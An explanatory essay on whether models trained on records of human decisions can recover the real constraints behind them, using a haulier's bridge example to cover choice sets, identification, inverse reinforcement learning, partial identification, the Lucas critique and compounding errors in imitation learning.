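# Can models learned from recorded human decisions capture the real constraints of those decisions?

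## What a record of decisions contains and what it omits

In machine learning, models can be trained on records of human decisions, such as the routes drivers took, the treatments doctors gave, the defendants judges released, or the buttons office workers clicked. Some of these models only predict what people will do next, while others advise people or act in their place. Constraints such as the law, the budget, or the strength of a road shaped the recorded decisions, so a model might learn those constraints from them, but whether it can depends first on what the record contains.

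Take a haulage firm whose records show that its lorries seldom cross a certain bridge. Each row gives the depot, the destination, the time, the lorry and the road the driver took, and in nearly every row that road is the ring road, which is longer. Several quite different facts could lie behind this:

- The bridge may be closed to lorries. (The few crossings would then be vehicles with a permit, or drivers who broke the rule.)
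- Crossing may be expensive, because of a toll.
- The drivers may dislike it, say because the lanes are narrow and the wind is bad.
- They may not know about it. Perhaps the satnav leaves it out.

The rows can look the same in each case, and another ten years of them would not help to tell the cases apart. Economists call this a problem of identification, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would settle a question. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes two extremes. At one, a person weighed every available option and took the best, so the choice reveals a preference. At the other, the person had access to only one option, or noticed only one, so the choice reveals nothing about preference. Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes, and the analyst does not know where.

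### The basic terms

A decision log records situations and the choices people made in them, sometimes with the outcomes. The haulage firm's rows are a decision log, and if the firm also stores arrival times and damage reports, the log includes outcomes, though only for the roads its lorries used. The log does not record which other roads a driver could have used, or why the driver did not use them. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe that an analyst usually has the final decisions but not the reasoning behind them, partly because experts struggle to put their own rules into words and partly because firms keep those rules secret.

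The feasible set is every option that physics, rules, money or time allowed. The consideration set is the options the person noticed and weighed, which may be fewer. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023), a work on the economic theory of attention, treats consideration as a step between the menu and the choice. Attention takes effort, so people examine a few of the options on the menu and pick from those. The choice set is the options the person actually chose among, whether feasibility or attention limited them. If a driver has no money for a bridge's toll or has never heard of the bridge, it isn't in the driver's choice set.

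A hard constraint rules an option out, while a soft constraint penalizes it but leaves it possible. A bridge deck that cannot carry a vehicle's weight is a hard constraint, and a toll is a soft one for anyone who can pay it. Definitions of "soft" vary somewhat in the literature. Holani and colleagues call a rule soft if a planner breaks it when the benefit is large enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a budget instead. Each action has a cost, and the expected total must not exceed a threshold. The constraint is hard if the threshold equals the lowest attainable cost, which is usually zero. If the threshold is higher, the constraint is soft, and some journeys may exceed the threshold as long as the average does not.

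The cost of an option, in the everyday sense, is what it uses up or puts at risk, such as a toll, fuel or twenty minutes. A consequence is what follows from taking the option, such as a late delivery or a cracked bridge deck. The two overlap, but a driver can often look up the toll beforehand, whereas the cracked deck appears in a log only after somebody has driven over it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The drivers' habits amount to a policy, and a model that replaces them also has one. A confounder is a factor that influenced both the choice and its outcome, and it does the most harm when the log omits it. Suppose drivers hear on the radio that the bridge is icy and take another route on those mornings. Ice affects their choice and would have affected the crossing, but the log doesn't record the radio report. The logged crossings all took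 place on mornings without ice, so they make the bridge look safer than it is.

A counterfactual is what would have happened had the person taken another option. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the counterfactual for action $a$ as $f(S, a, U)$, where $S$ is the situation, $U$ is the hidden confounder, and $f$ is the process that turns a situation and an action into the next situation. $S$ and $U$ keep the values they had on that occasion. For a driver who took the ring road, the counterfactual is how the crossing would have gone that same morning. Knowing that the driver took the ring road changes the answer, because mornings on which drivers went round are icier than average, and a crossing on one of those mornings would have gone worse than one would predict from the logged crossings.

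Coverage is the extent to which the log contains each relevant action in each relevant situation. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Yu, 2026) describes the coverage that mathematical guarantees commonly require. Every pair of situation and action that the new policy would produce must also occur in the log, and the pair's frequency under the new policy, divided by its frequency in the log, must stay below a fixed bound. A policy that sends heavy lorries over the bridge fails this requirement if the log has no heavy lorry on it. Zhu and Yu say this requirement is often prohibitive in practice. Constraints make it even harder to meet, because the more consistently people obeyed a rule, the fewer records there are of what happens when someone breaks it. Extra data of the wrong kind may not help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a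 robot inserting a cup. If the logs contain no successful insertion, more failed ones may not reveal the right adjustment.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the log and those in which someone uses the model. It can occur because the world changes, as when the council closes the ring road, or because the model's own actions lead to places the drivers never went. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning policies from fixed logs, describes such learning as essentially answering "what if" questions and identifies distribution shift as the fundamental difficulty.

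Grounding, finally, is agreement between what a model predicts each decision will cause and what it actually causes. (In robotics, the word often means tying an instruction to the objects in view.) *Physical AI* makes a closely related point, that robots that plan by comparing possible actions need predictions that capture how the outcome depends on the action. A route planner is badly grounded if it predicts that a heavy lorry will reach the far bank in four minutes over a bridge whose deck would break under the lorry, no matter how closely its routes resemble those of real drivers.

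### Three different jobs for a model

Someone who trains a model on the haulage log may want it to predict the next recorded choice, state the constraints behind the choices, or choose well once those constraints change. People easily confuse these goals because a model that predicts well seems to have understood something.

A model that answers "ring road" for nearly every lorry predicts well whatever the reason lorries avoid the bridge, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has learned the reason. The table gives the likely result under each explanation when something changes, assuming only one explanation holds.

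| Why lorries avoid the bridge | The toll ends | The satnav adds the bridge | The ring road shuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to lorries | No change | No change | Lorries still may not cross |
| Expensive | Crossings rise | No change | Lorries cross and pay |
| Disliked | Little change | Little change | Most lorries cross, reluctantly |
| Unknown to drivers | No change | Crossings rise | Some drivers find it, others wait |

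Four worlds have the same log but different futures, so accuracy on that log can't be used to distinguish them. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because lorries seldom cross the bridge and a model that always answers "ring road" is almost always right. The few rows that might contain information about the bridge have little effect on the average.

A real project's measure of success can have the same limit. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) define a task in which a model predicts a person's next actions from a history of their screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They list the person's constraints among the things an assistant should understand, but their training reward measures how closely the predicted actions resemble the ones that followed. That reward is sensible for prediction, though a model could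 earn it by learning either the constraints or habits that happen to go along with them.

Stating the constraints is also not enough for choosing well. A model may correctly report that the bridge has a weight limit but fail to predict how long the queue will be once the council lifts the limit. Predicting what drivers would do after the change is a further problem; Molinari treats predicting choices from altered choice sets as separate from learning preferences. Even a perfect forecast of the drivers' choices is only as good a guide as the drivers' judgement. Conversely, a dispatcher can sometimes choose well without stating any constraint, by sending one lorry over the bridge and timing it.

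### Three families of model

Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation, and then lets it act. In the procedure described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, the designer collects expert decisions, for instance from a human operator's logs, and chooses a form for the policy and a loss that measures the gap between the policy's actions and the expert's. The designer then fits the policy to make the loss small. For a policy $\pi$ that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the log, which is large when the policy gave a low probability to what the person did. The method requires no account of how the world works or of what the expert wanted, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) counts this simplicity as its main advantage. However, the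 policy represents the bridge only as a small probability, with no reason attached. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that the aim is generally to replicate the expert, not to do better. A policy cloned from drivers who overlook a usable bridge will therefore overlook it too, and will score highly for doing so.

Inverse models work backwards from the choices to a problem that would make them sensible. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the general scheme. The analyst writes down a forward problem, in which a decision-maker minimises some objective over a feasible set, and leaves open some parameters of the objective, the constraints or both. The inverse problem is to find values for those parameters that make the observed decisions optimal, or nearly so. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goals (rewards) that would make the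 behaviour sensible, while constraint inference looks for the actions or states that were ruled out. Since different pairs of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, as Liu and colleagues point out, methods for constraint inference usually take the rewards as given. If the analyst assumes that drivers want only to save time, their avoidance of a short cut over the bridge looks like a prohibition. If the analyst assumes instead that the bridge is open, the same records suggest that crossing it has a cost or that drivers dislike it. Holani and colleagues estimate costs and soft rules together, but they take the hard constraints as known and supply the list of candidate rules. In return for such assumptions, the user gets a model they can edit, for example by lifting the weight limit and solving the problem again to find a new route.

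Large sequence models treat a history of events as a language model treats the words of a text, and learn from many logs at once to predict what comes next. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) cites Gato and VPT as early examples; VPT learned from videos of people playing Minecraft. Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, describes industrial systems of this type for recommendations, purchases, payments and workforce activity. Some firms now also record employees' screens to train software agents. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) notes that such a model can represent people's behaviour or the workings of their environment, depending on which part of the sequence it predicts. Predicting only the next action is behavioural cloning on a larger scale. If the model also predicts what each action leads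 to, its predictions give a possible account of consequences, which is likely to be most reliable for actions that the logs cover well. In the bridge example, wider logs may help if, for instance, they include a town where the toll changed, but would help much less if they only added ten thousand firms whose lorries all go round for unrecorded reasons.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

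Mathematical proofs can show that two different sets of constraints produce exactly the same log, so no model of any size can distinguish them from that log alone. They can also show which extra assumption or data would distinguish them. But a proof applies to real decisions only to the extent that its assumptions hold, and it does not establish how often real logs are as uninformative as the worst case.

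In tests on maps, board games and simulated worlds, the experimenter knows the true rules and can check directly whether a model has recovered them, which is rarely possible with a haulier's drivers. But the results may not transfer to real decisions, because these worlds are small, the demonstrator is often a program that pursues a known goal without mistakes, and the log can be far more complete than anything a firm or a hospital keeps.

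Field records come from people with real budgets and deadlines, but for most of these records nobody has a full list of the constraints. Researchers therefore usually test whether the model reproduces choices held back from training, which again measures prediction. Sometimes an interview or a written rulebook provides a partial check on the constraints themselves. If the records include outcomes, researchers can also estimate whether different choices would have turned out better, though confounders missing from the records can bias the estimate.

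Predicting behaviour after conditions change is a harder test. If a model fitted while the toll was in force correctly predicts how many lorries cross once it ends, it has done something that a mere summary of habits probably could not. One such success supports using the model for tolls, but gives weaker support for using it for a flood or a new weight limit.

Systems that act and then learn from the result can observe consequences most directly, because they can generate the records that the log lacks. If the bridge can bear the weight, the firm can send a lorry across for the cost of the toll. Where a wrong trial could kill someone, as in medicine, Zhu and Yu note that experimenting just to see what happens is impractical, so the log may be most of the available evidence.

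## What choices alone can prove about options and costs

Economists and machine-learning researchers often use the same formula to describe how people choose. Each option $c$ has a utility $u(c)$, a number that is higher the more the person values that option. If $C$ is the choice set, the probability that the person picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(u(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(u(c'))}$$

The denominator sums $\exp(u)$ over every option in the choice set, so the probabilities add up to one. People usually pick what they value most, but not always. Only differences in utility matter, because adding the same amount to every option's utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two options, the difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other.

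An analyst can fit the utilities to a decision log, but the formula needs $C$ before the fitting starts, and the log usually doesn't contain it. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that the standard method, which goes back to Daniel McFadden's work of 1974, assumes that the analyst observes the choice set. When analysts don't observe it, they most often assume, sometimes without saying so, that everybody chose from all the feasible options or from some known part of them. Charles Manski discussed the problem as early as 1977. It hasn't gone away in machine learning, where a cloned policy typically computes its probabilities with this same formula over one fixed list of actions. (In simulations, some wrong guesses about $C$ do no harm and others do a great deal.)

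### The bridge in numbers

The same record of choices can fit opposite preferences, depending on which options were available. Suppose that in a haulier's log 40% of trips cross the bridge and 60% take the ring road. If every driver may use either road, the odds are 60 to 40, so drivers mildly prefer the ring road, with a utility gap of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. But if the council bars half of the lorries from the bridge and the drivers of the other half cross it on 80% of their trips, the log still has 40% of trips crossing the bridge. In that case drivers prefer the bridge, with a utility gap of $\ln 4 = 1.39$.

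If the log doesn't show which lorries the council bars, then under both explanations each row has a 40% chance of recording the bridge as the choice, so the usual behavioural-cloning loss is 0.67 for both.

Then the council lets every lorry cross. If it had barred none before, 40% of trips will still use the bridge. If it had barred half, the figure will rise to 80%, assuming that the barred drivers have the same tastes as the others. More generally, if it had barred a share $b$ of the lorries, the rest must have crossed on $0.4/(1-b)$ of their trips to produce the log. Since $b$ can be anything from zero to 60%, the log is consistent with any forecast from 40% to 100%. Economists faced a similar forecasting problem when Boston changed which schools each family could apply to.

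An analyst can also describe a ban as an extreme dislike. As $u(\text{bridge})$ falls towards minus infinity, the probability of crossing falls to zero, as it does when the bridge is removed from $C$. This description fits the log while the ban lasts, but fails when the ban ends, because a real dislike would presumably remain.

Beliefs add another ambiguity. In 2004 Manski argued that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that it would be better to ask people for their expectations than to assume them. Suppose the ring road takes ten minutes longer than the bridge. One driver thinks there is a 50% chance of a queue at the bridge and minds a queue as much as 30 minutes of extra driving, so she minds the risk as much as 15 extra minutes. Another thinks the chance is only 10%, but because he has a delivery slot to meet, he minds a queue as much as 150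 minutes of extra driving. The risk is therefore also equivalent to 15 minutes for him, and both drivers take the ring road. If the council then puts up a sign with the true chance, 10%, she will switch to the bridge and he will stay on the ring road.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem with sequences of actions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved in 2000. An agent moves between states, each state $s$ pays a reward $R(s)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below one makes later rewards count for less. The theorem says that an observed policy $\pi$ is optimal for the rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

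$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward that the agent collects from each starting state by following the observed policy $\pi$. The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of reaching each next state under $\pi$ and under action $a$. So the condition means that the agent could never do better by taking $a$ for one step and then returning to $\pi$.

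These inequalities define a region of possible rewards. The region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes every choice equally good. Some of the other ambiguity is harmless because, as Amin and Singh explain, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes no decision in any environment.

The harmful kind appears in their maze example. An agent takes the shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. It may value only $x$, or it may also put a smaller value on another square, $y$, and pass through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ runs that way. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in that maze. Suppose the experimenter then moves the walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, and the agent goes to $y$. No amount of observation in the original maze could have revealed that preference.

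This theorem assumes the environment is known, including which moves are possible. In the haulier's case, uncertainty about rewards therefore adds to the uncertainty about which roads were open.

It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. The analyst in their setting knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, and only has to split the policy into planner and reward. Even then, any reward fits, because one can pair it with a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of the reward.

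The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this doesn't help. They construct three absurd accounts that all fit:

- The person has no goals and just follows the policy.
- The person's only goal is to take whichever action they do take, and they succeed every time.
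- The person's goal is to avoid those same actions, and they always do the worst thing by their own lights.

Given the policy, each of these accounts takes very little extra code. Any account that fits must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so no other account can be much shorter. A realistic account must specify the person's actual goals and biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann expect to take more code. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives also leaves the behaviour the same and hardly changes the length of the code. It is then hard to tell a driver who wants quick deliveries and plans well from one who wants slow deliveries but plans for the opposite of what he wants.

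We would reject the second story about a real driver because we know things about people that aren't in the log. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a model needs such assumptions about people built in. Without them, the potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues implying that, whatever policy a model adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour would make that policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

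The simplicity argument is less solid than the rest. It is only partly formal, and it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. It also doesn't show that modest assumptions about people work badly in practice. The milder version of the problem seems hard to escape. A driver may avoid the bridge because he dislikes it or because he misjudges the traffic, and telling which requires an assumption about drivers.

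### Extra data that can settle the question

One remedy is to find something that changes people's options without changing their tastes. If the council suspended its bar in randomly chosen weeks, the haulier could see whether crossings stayed at 40% or rose to 80%. Economists look for naturally occurring equivalents of such an experiment. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) suggests advertising, which in many settings may make people aware of a product without making them like it more.

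We can't confirm from the log that the variable has no effect on preferences, and the assumption is sometimes doubtful. Barseghyan and colleagues describe a study of English hospital patients by Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in which the referring doctor decides which hospitals to offer. The study assumes that waiting times and death rates affect only the patient's preferences, and that distance affects only the doctor's list. But some patients probably care how far they have to travel. Recording the options themselves is safer where possible. Barseghyan and colleagues mention researchers who used stock records from vending machines and surveys of the insurance quotes that customers had received.

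Repeated choices by the same person can also help distinguish explanations that predict the same crossing rate for single trips. Suppose the haulier's log names the driver, each driver always has the same lorry, and we look at three trips per driver. If everyone may cross and does so 40% of the time, independently on each trip, then $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of drivers will have no crossings. If the council bars half of the lorries and the other drivers cross 80% of the time, then all the drivers of barred lorries and $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the rest will have no crossings, which is about 50% of all drivers.

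Aguiar and Kashaev prove a general version of this. If the log has at least three choices per person, it can be used to work out how common each choice set is and how often people with that set pick each option in it. The proof requires four conditions. Each person's choice set must stay the same throughout. Among people with the same set and the same recorded characteristics, one choice must not help to predict the next. Everyone must have some chance of picking each option in their set. Finally, no set's pattern of choices can be a weighted sum of the other sets' patterns.

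That last condition limits how many different choice sets a short history can reveal. With two roads, three trips are enough if some drivers have only the ring road and the rest have both. If a third group can use only the bridge, perhaps because their lorries are too tall for a tunnel on the ring road, three trips are too few, but five are enough. For $Y$ options, a history of $2Y + 1$ choices is long enough whatever sets people have. Shorter histories can work if the sets are few or nested. In Aguiar and Kashaev's restaurant example, a cyclist can reach every place that a pedestrian can, and a motorist can reach all of those and more.

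For someone who wants to learn constraints, these conditions give a lot away. A driver who may cross the bridge but never would counts as a driver without the bridge in his choice set. The method also rules out lasting differences in taste among people with the same set, unless the recorded characteristics account for them. (Aguiar and Kashaev relax the independence condition so that each choice can depend on the previous one, but this takes at least five choices per person.)

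They applied the method to breakfast cereal, using three consecutive shopping trips from each of 47,509 American households in 2016–2018. The options were store brands, General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker and everything else. With only three trips per household, the method allows at most five choice sets in each of the 34 local markets. About 40% of households turned out to choose among all five options, while about 16% had a single brand in their choice set. Quaker was in the choice sets of roughly 58% of households, compared with about 80% for the other brands.

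This changed the estimates of how people respond to price. The standard analysis, which assumes that everyone considers all five options, gives a price coefficient of −16.1, where a more negative number means that higher prices deter buyers more. The new estimate is −5.8 for households that did consider all five and −56.5 for those that considered everything except Quaker. In the largest market, the standard analysis implies that a 1% rise in Quaker's price would cut its share by 2.4%, compared with 0.7% in the new analysis. The effect is smaller largely because many of the people who weren't buying Quaker weren't considering it at any price.

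Nobody has a list of what these households considered, so the only direct check comes from simulated shoppers. In the harder of two simulated markets, with 2,000 shoppers, the method recovered all five choice sets in 29% of runs, although it got just over four of the five right on average. With 50,000 shoppers, it recovered all five in 93.5% of runs. The cereal data have about 1,400 households per market, so the sets for any one market could well contain errors. Even correct choice sets wouldn't show why a brand is missing, since a shop that doesn't stock Quaker and a shopper who never looks at the Quaker shelf produce the same set. Only the first is a constraint that a planner could remove by changing what the shop sells.

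Another remedy is to watch the same agent in several environments, as in the maze with the moved walls. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can arrange any environment. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For each other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble, halving the range of possible values each time, until the estimate of the state's value is precise enough. Each environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision.

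Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also ran a simulation in which the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. With 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with about 0.97 for 25 mazes drawn at random. Choosing the mazes therefore made the estimates much more accurate, but a firm that has to wait for accidental road closures can't choose its environments.

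Fewer environments may do if the agent's choices have some randomness in them, because the frequency of the less popular actions then carries information too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two are typically enough for such an agent. In a single environment, one can take any function $w$ of the state and add

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, w(s')$$

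to the reward, where $\mathcal{T}$ gives the chances of each next state, without changing what the agent does. Roughly speaking, this moves reward from one point on a route to another. If every lorry that enters the bridge also leaves it, the log can't show whether drivers dislike the near end or the far end. A new slip road halfway across would reveal it. Two environments settle the reward, up to a constant, if no adjustment of this form works in both of them except adding a constant.

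These results assume that the rewards are the same in every environment, and that the analyst knows how each environment works and how the agent plans. The last assumption matters most when the agent is a person. Armstrong and Mindermann say that if the agent makes mistakes of an unknown kind, observing it in more environments may not resolve the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes earlier work as using several environments to imitate the agent in those same environments, and aims instead to use them to prepare for new tasks.

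### Reporting a range instead of a single answer

If none of this extra data exists, an analyst can still use the log to rule out some answers. Economists call this partial identification, and it leaves a range of possible answers. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person's choice set has some minimum size. They assume nothing about how the sets arise or whether people with particular tastes tend to have particular sets.

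Suppose there are five feasible options and everyone chooses from at least three. In the worst case, a person's two favourites are missing and they take their third choice. So whatever someone picked, it must be among their top three. In general, with $n$ feasible options and a minimum of $\kappa$, the pick is among the top $n - \kappa + 1$. Write $D^*_\kappa$ for those top options and $d$ for the recorded choice. Then for any group of options $K$,

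$$\Pr(d \in K) \le P(D^*_\kappa \cap K \neq \emptyset)$$

The left side is the share of people who chose something in $K$, which can be computed from the log. The right side is the share who have at least one member of $K$ among their top options, which depends on the proposed preferences. The analyst compares the two sides separately for each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, and rejects any proposed preferences that break the inequality for some $K$. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that this test uses all the information in the observed choices, because any preferences that pass could have produced exactly those choices under some pattern of choice sets.

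With only two roads, assuming that every driver had at least two options means that everyone had both, and assuming at least one rules out nothing. But Barseghyan and colleagues also offer a variant that limits how likely anyone is to have just one option. Suppose the ring road is open to all, and the chance of being barred from the bridge is below a set limit for every driver, whatever their taste. If 40% of the choices in the log are crossings, different limits give the following ranges for the share of crossings if no one were barred.

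| Highest chance of being barred | Crossings after the bar ends |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 40–44% |
| 25% | 40–53% |
| 50% | 40–80% |

A haulier who is confident that the council bars few lorries gets a useful forecast. Without any idea of how many it bars, the haulier gets a range too wide to plan with, because the log alone doesn't support a narrower one.

Barseghyan and colleagues used the full method on car insurance. Their data cover 111,890 households that first bought collision cover from an American insurer between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the amount it would have to pay after a crash, of \$100, \$200, \$250, \$500 or \$1,000. A lower deductible costs more, so the choice partly reflects how much the household dislikes risk. But the researchers didn't know which deductibles a sales agent had quoted, or which ones a household had dismissed because it couldn't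 have paid \$1,000 after a crash. They assumed everyone chose from at least three deductibles, the highest minimum the data allowed.

The result is a risk premium, the amount a household would pay above its expected loss to be rid of a risk. A 10% chance of losing \$1,000 is an expected loss of \$100. For that risk, at the average level of risk aversion, the 95% confidence interval for the premium runs from \$62 to \$307. The data are also compatible with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

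That interval is wide, and stronger assumptions make it much narrower. If every choice set of a given size is equally likely, the interval is \$115 to \$117. If each deductible has its own fixed chance of entering a household's choice set, it is \$211 to \$216. These two intervals come from the same households but don't overlap. Their precision comes from the assumptions about choice sets, and the data reject the assumption that sets of a given size are equally likely.

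If we also assume that the size of a household's choice set doesn't depend on its risk aversion, the log implies that at least 76% of households had fewer than five deductibles to choose from. Much of the evidence comes from the \$200 deductible. At this insurer's prices, moving from \$100 to \$200 saved exactly as much as moving from \$200 to \$250. Suppose each move saved \$8. A risk-neutral household should accept \$100 more of the cost of a crash if its chance of a claim is below 8%, and another \$50 if the chance is below 16%. Any household that gains from the first move should therefore make the second too, so none should choose \$200. Plausible levels of risk aversion hardly change this. Yet 15.2% of households chose \$200, more than chose \$100 and \$250 combined.

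Missing options would explain this, since a household that never saw the \$250 deductible might sensibly pick \$200. But people may also have made mistakes, or simply preferred a round number. Barseghyan and colleagues tested how much these possibilities affect their bounds on risk aversion by adding random noise to the value that households place on each deductible. When the typical size of the noise was 10% of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average risk aversion was essentially unchanged. At 50%, the log was compatible with every household being neutral about risk. How much an analyst can learn about preferences from a log of choices therefore depends partly on how much error they assume people made, which they can't determine from the log alone.

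## Why a model that fits the record can fail when conditions change

Ambiguities in a decision log do little harm to a forecast while conditions stay the same. How much a forecaster needs to know about the reasons for people's choices depends on what will change. The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that answering many policy questions requires only some combination of the facts about people's tastes and circumstances, and that this combination is often much easier to estimate than each fact separately.

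Suppose the council plans to raise the bridge toll from £5 to £8. If the toll has varied between £4 and £10 for reasons unrelated to traffic, the haulier can look up how many lorries crossed at £8, without a theory of how drivers choose. If the toll has always been £5, the log has no crossings at £8. The haulier might still use past changes in fuel prices to estimate how drivers trade money against time, and forecast from that, provided drivers treat a pound of toll like a pound of fuel. The haulier doesn't need a separate estimate of how much drivers dislike the wind on the bridge unless the wind will change too, for example because the council is building a windbreak.

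Heckman and Vytlacil separate three tasks: measuring what a past policy did, forecasting its effects in a new environment, and predicting the effects of a policy nobody has tried. They write that an explicit economic model can do all three if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that its parameters stay the same when the policy changes.

### When people adjust to the change

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), attacked that condition for the large economic models of his day. Economists had fitted their equations to past spending, investment and wages, and the models forecast the next few quarters well. Governments then used the same equations to compare policies. Lucas argued that these comparisons were invalid however good the forecasts were. The equations describe how people decide, people decide partly on the basis of what they expect, and a new policy changes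 what it makes sense to expect. (He credited Marschak, among others, with having anticipated much of this.)

One of his examples concerns inflation. Sellers see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When prices rise faster than they expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand for their own product, and so produce more. In simplified form,

$$y_t = y^*_t + a(\Delta p_t - \pi)$$

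where $y_t$ is output, $y^*_t$ is normal output, $\Delta p_t$ is inflation, $\pi$ is the inflation that sellers expected and $a$ measures how strongly they respond. While inflation averages 2%, years of 4% inflation have above-normal output, and an economist who plots the two finds a stable relationship. Suppose the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently in order to raise output. Sellers come to expect 4%, the bracket returns to zero, and output goes back to normal. Another fifty years of data from before the change would have made the economist's line more precise without making it a better guide to this policy.

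The errors can be large. Lucas discusses estimates of how a US tax credit affected firms' purchases of equipment, which assumed the credit was permanent. He then considers a credit that is typically absent for five years and available for one, and supposes that firms know this. They have a strong reason to buy while the credit lasts, because equipment will return to full price the following year. In his calculation, this credit raises the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He expected the figure to be somewhat lower if the calculation included more realistic delays in investment.

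A forecast can also miss the effect of a change that people know about in advance. In another of Lucas's examples, consumers spend a fixed share of what they regard as their lasting income, which they estimate from past pay. An economist can fit their spending closely with a weighted average of past pay. If the government announces a permanent income supplement, consumers who believe the announcement raise their spending at once, but the fitted formula's forecast rises only gradually, as the supplement builds up in the average. With a discount factor of 0.95 and each earlier year given 70% of the weight of the year after it, Lucas's formula forecasts about a third of the true rise in the first year and two thirds in the third year.

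The equations forecast well despite this fragility because forecasters kept re-estimating them and correcting them for recent errors, so the models followed changes in behaviour after they had happened. A haulage model retrained every month could similarly be accurate in nearly every month without ever having predicted the effect of a road closure in advance.

Lucas thought economists could still forecast the effects of a policy change by estimating how people's decision rules depend on the policy. He considered this feasible if the government announces the change and people understand it, but saw little hope of predicting the response if policy shifts in unannounced steps. His method also assumes that people choose well given what they expect. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption cannot be inferred from choices alone.

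A model trained on a decision log can fail in two ways when conditions change. Suppose dispatchers send lorries out at five on Fridays because the bridge is jammed by six. The council widens the bridge, and within a few weeks the dispatchers change their habit. A policy cloned from the old log no longer predicts what they do. If the firm uses that policy to dispatch its lorries, they will also keep leaving at five, even though the reason for leaving then is gone.

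### When the model's own actions change the conditions

Even if outside conditions stay the same, a cloned policy's own actions can lead it into situations the expert never reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps.

The argument is short. Let a trip have $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and suppose the model's action differs from the expert's in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert meets. Up to the first difference, the model is where the expert would have been. The chance of at least one difference during the trip is at most $T\epsilon$. After it, the model could be anywhere, and in the worst case it pays the maximum on every step, which adds at most $T$. Writing $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the model's policy and $\pi^*$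 for the expert's, we get

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100. This is also the maximum total cost over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing at these numbers.

Actual losses depend on what happens after a mistake. A lorry that goes wrong on 1% of steps will average one wrong step in 100 if it always gets straight back on course, but about 37 if it never does. Without recovery, wrong steps increase faster than distance, which is easier to see at a lower error rate. At 0.1%, a lorry that never recovers averages about 4.9 wrong steps in 100 and 18.8 in 200, nearly four times as many over twice the distance.

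*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example from Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If the model is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, the paper's formula implies that the model will make about 29 errors in 100 items when it has to use its own previous prediction instead.

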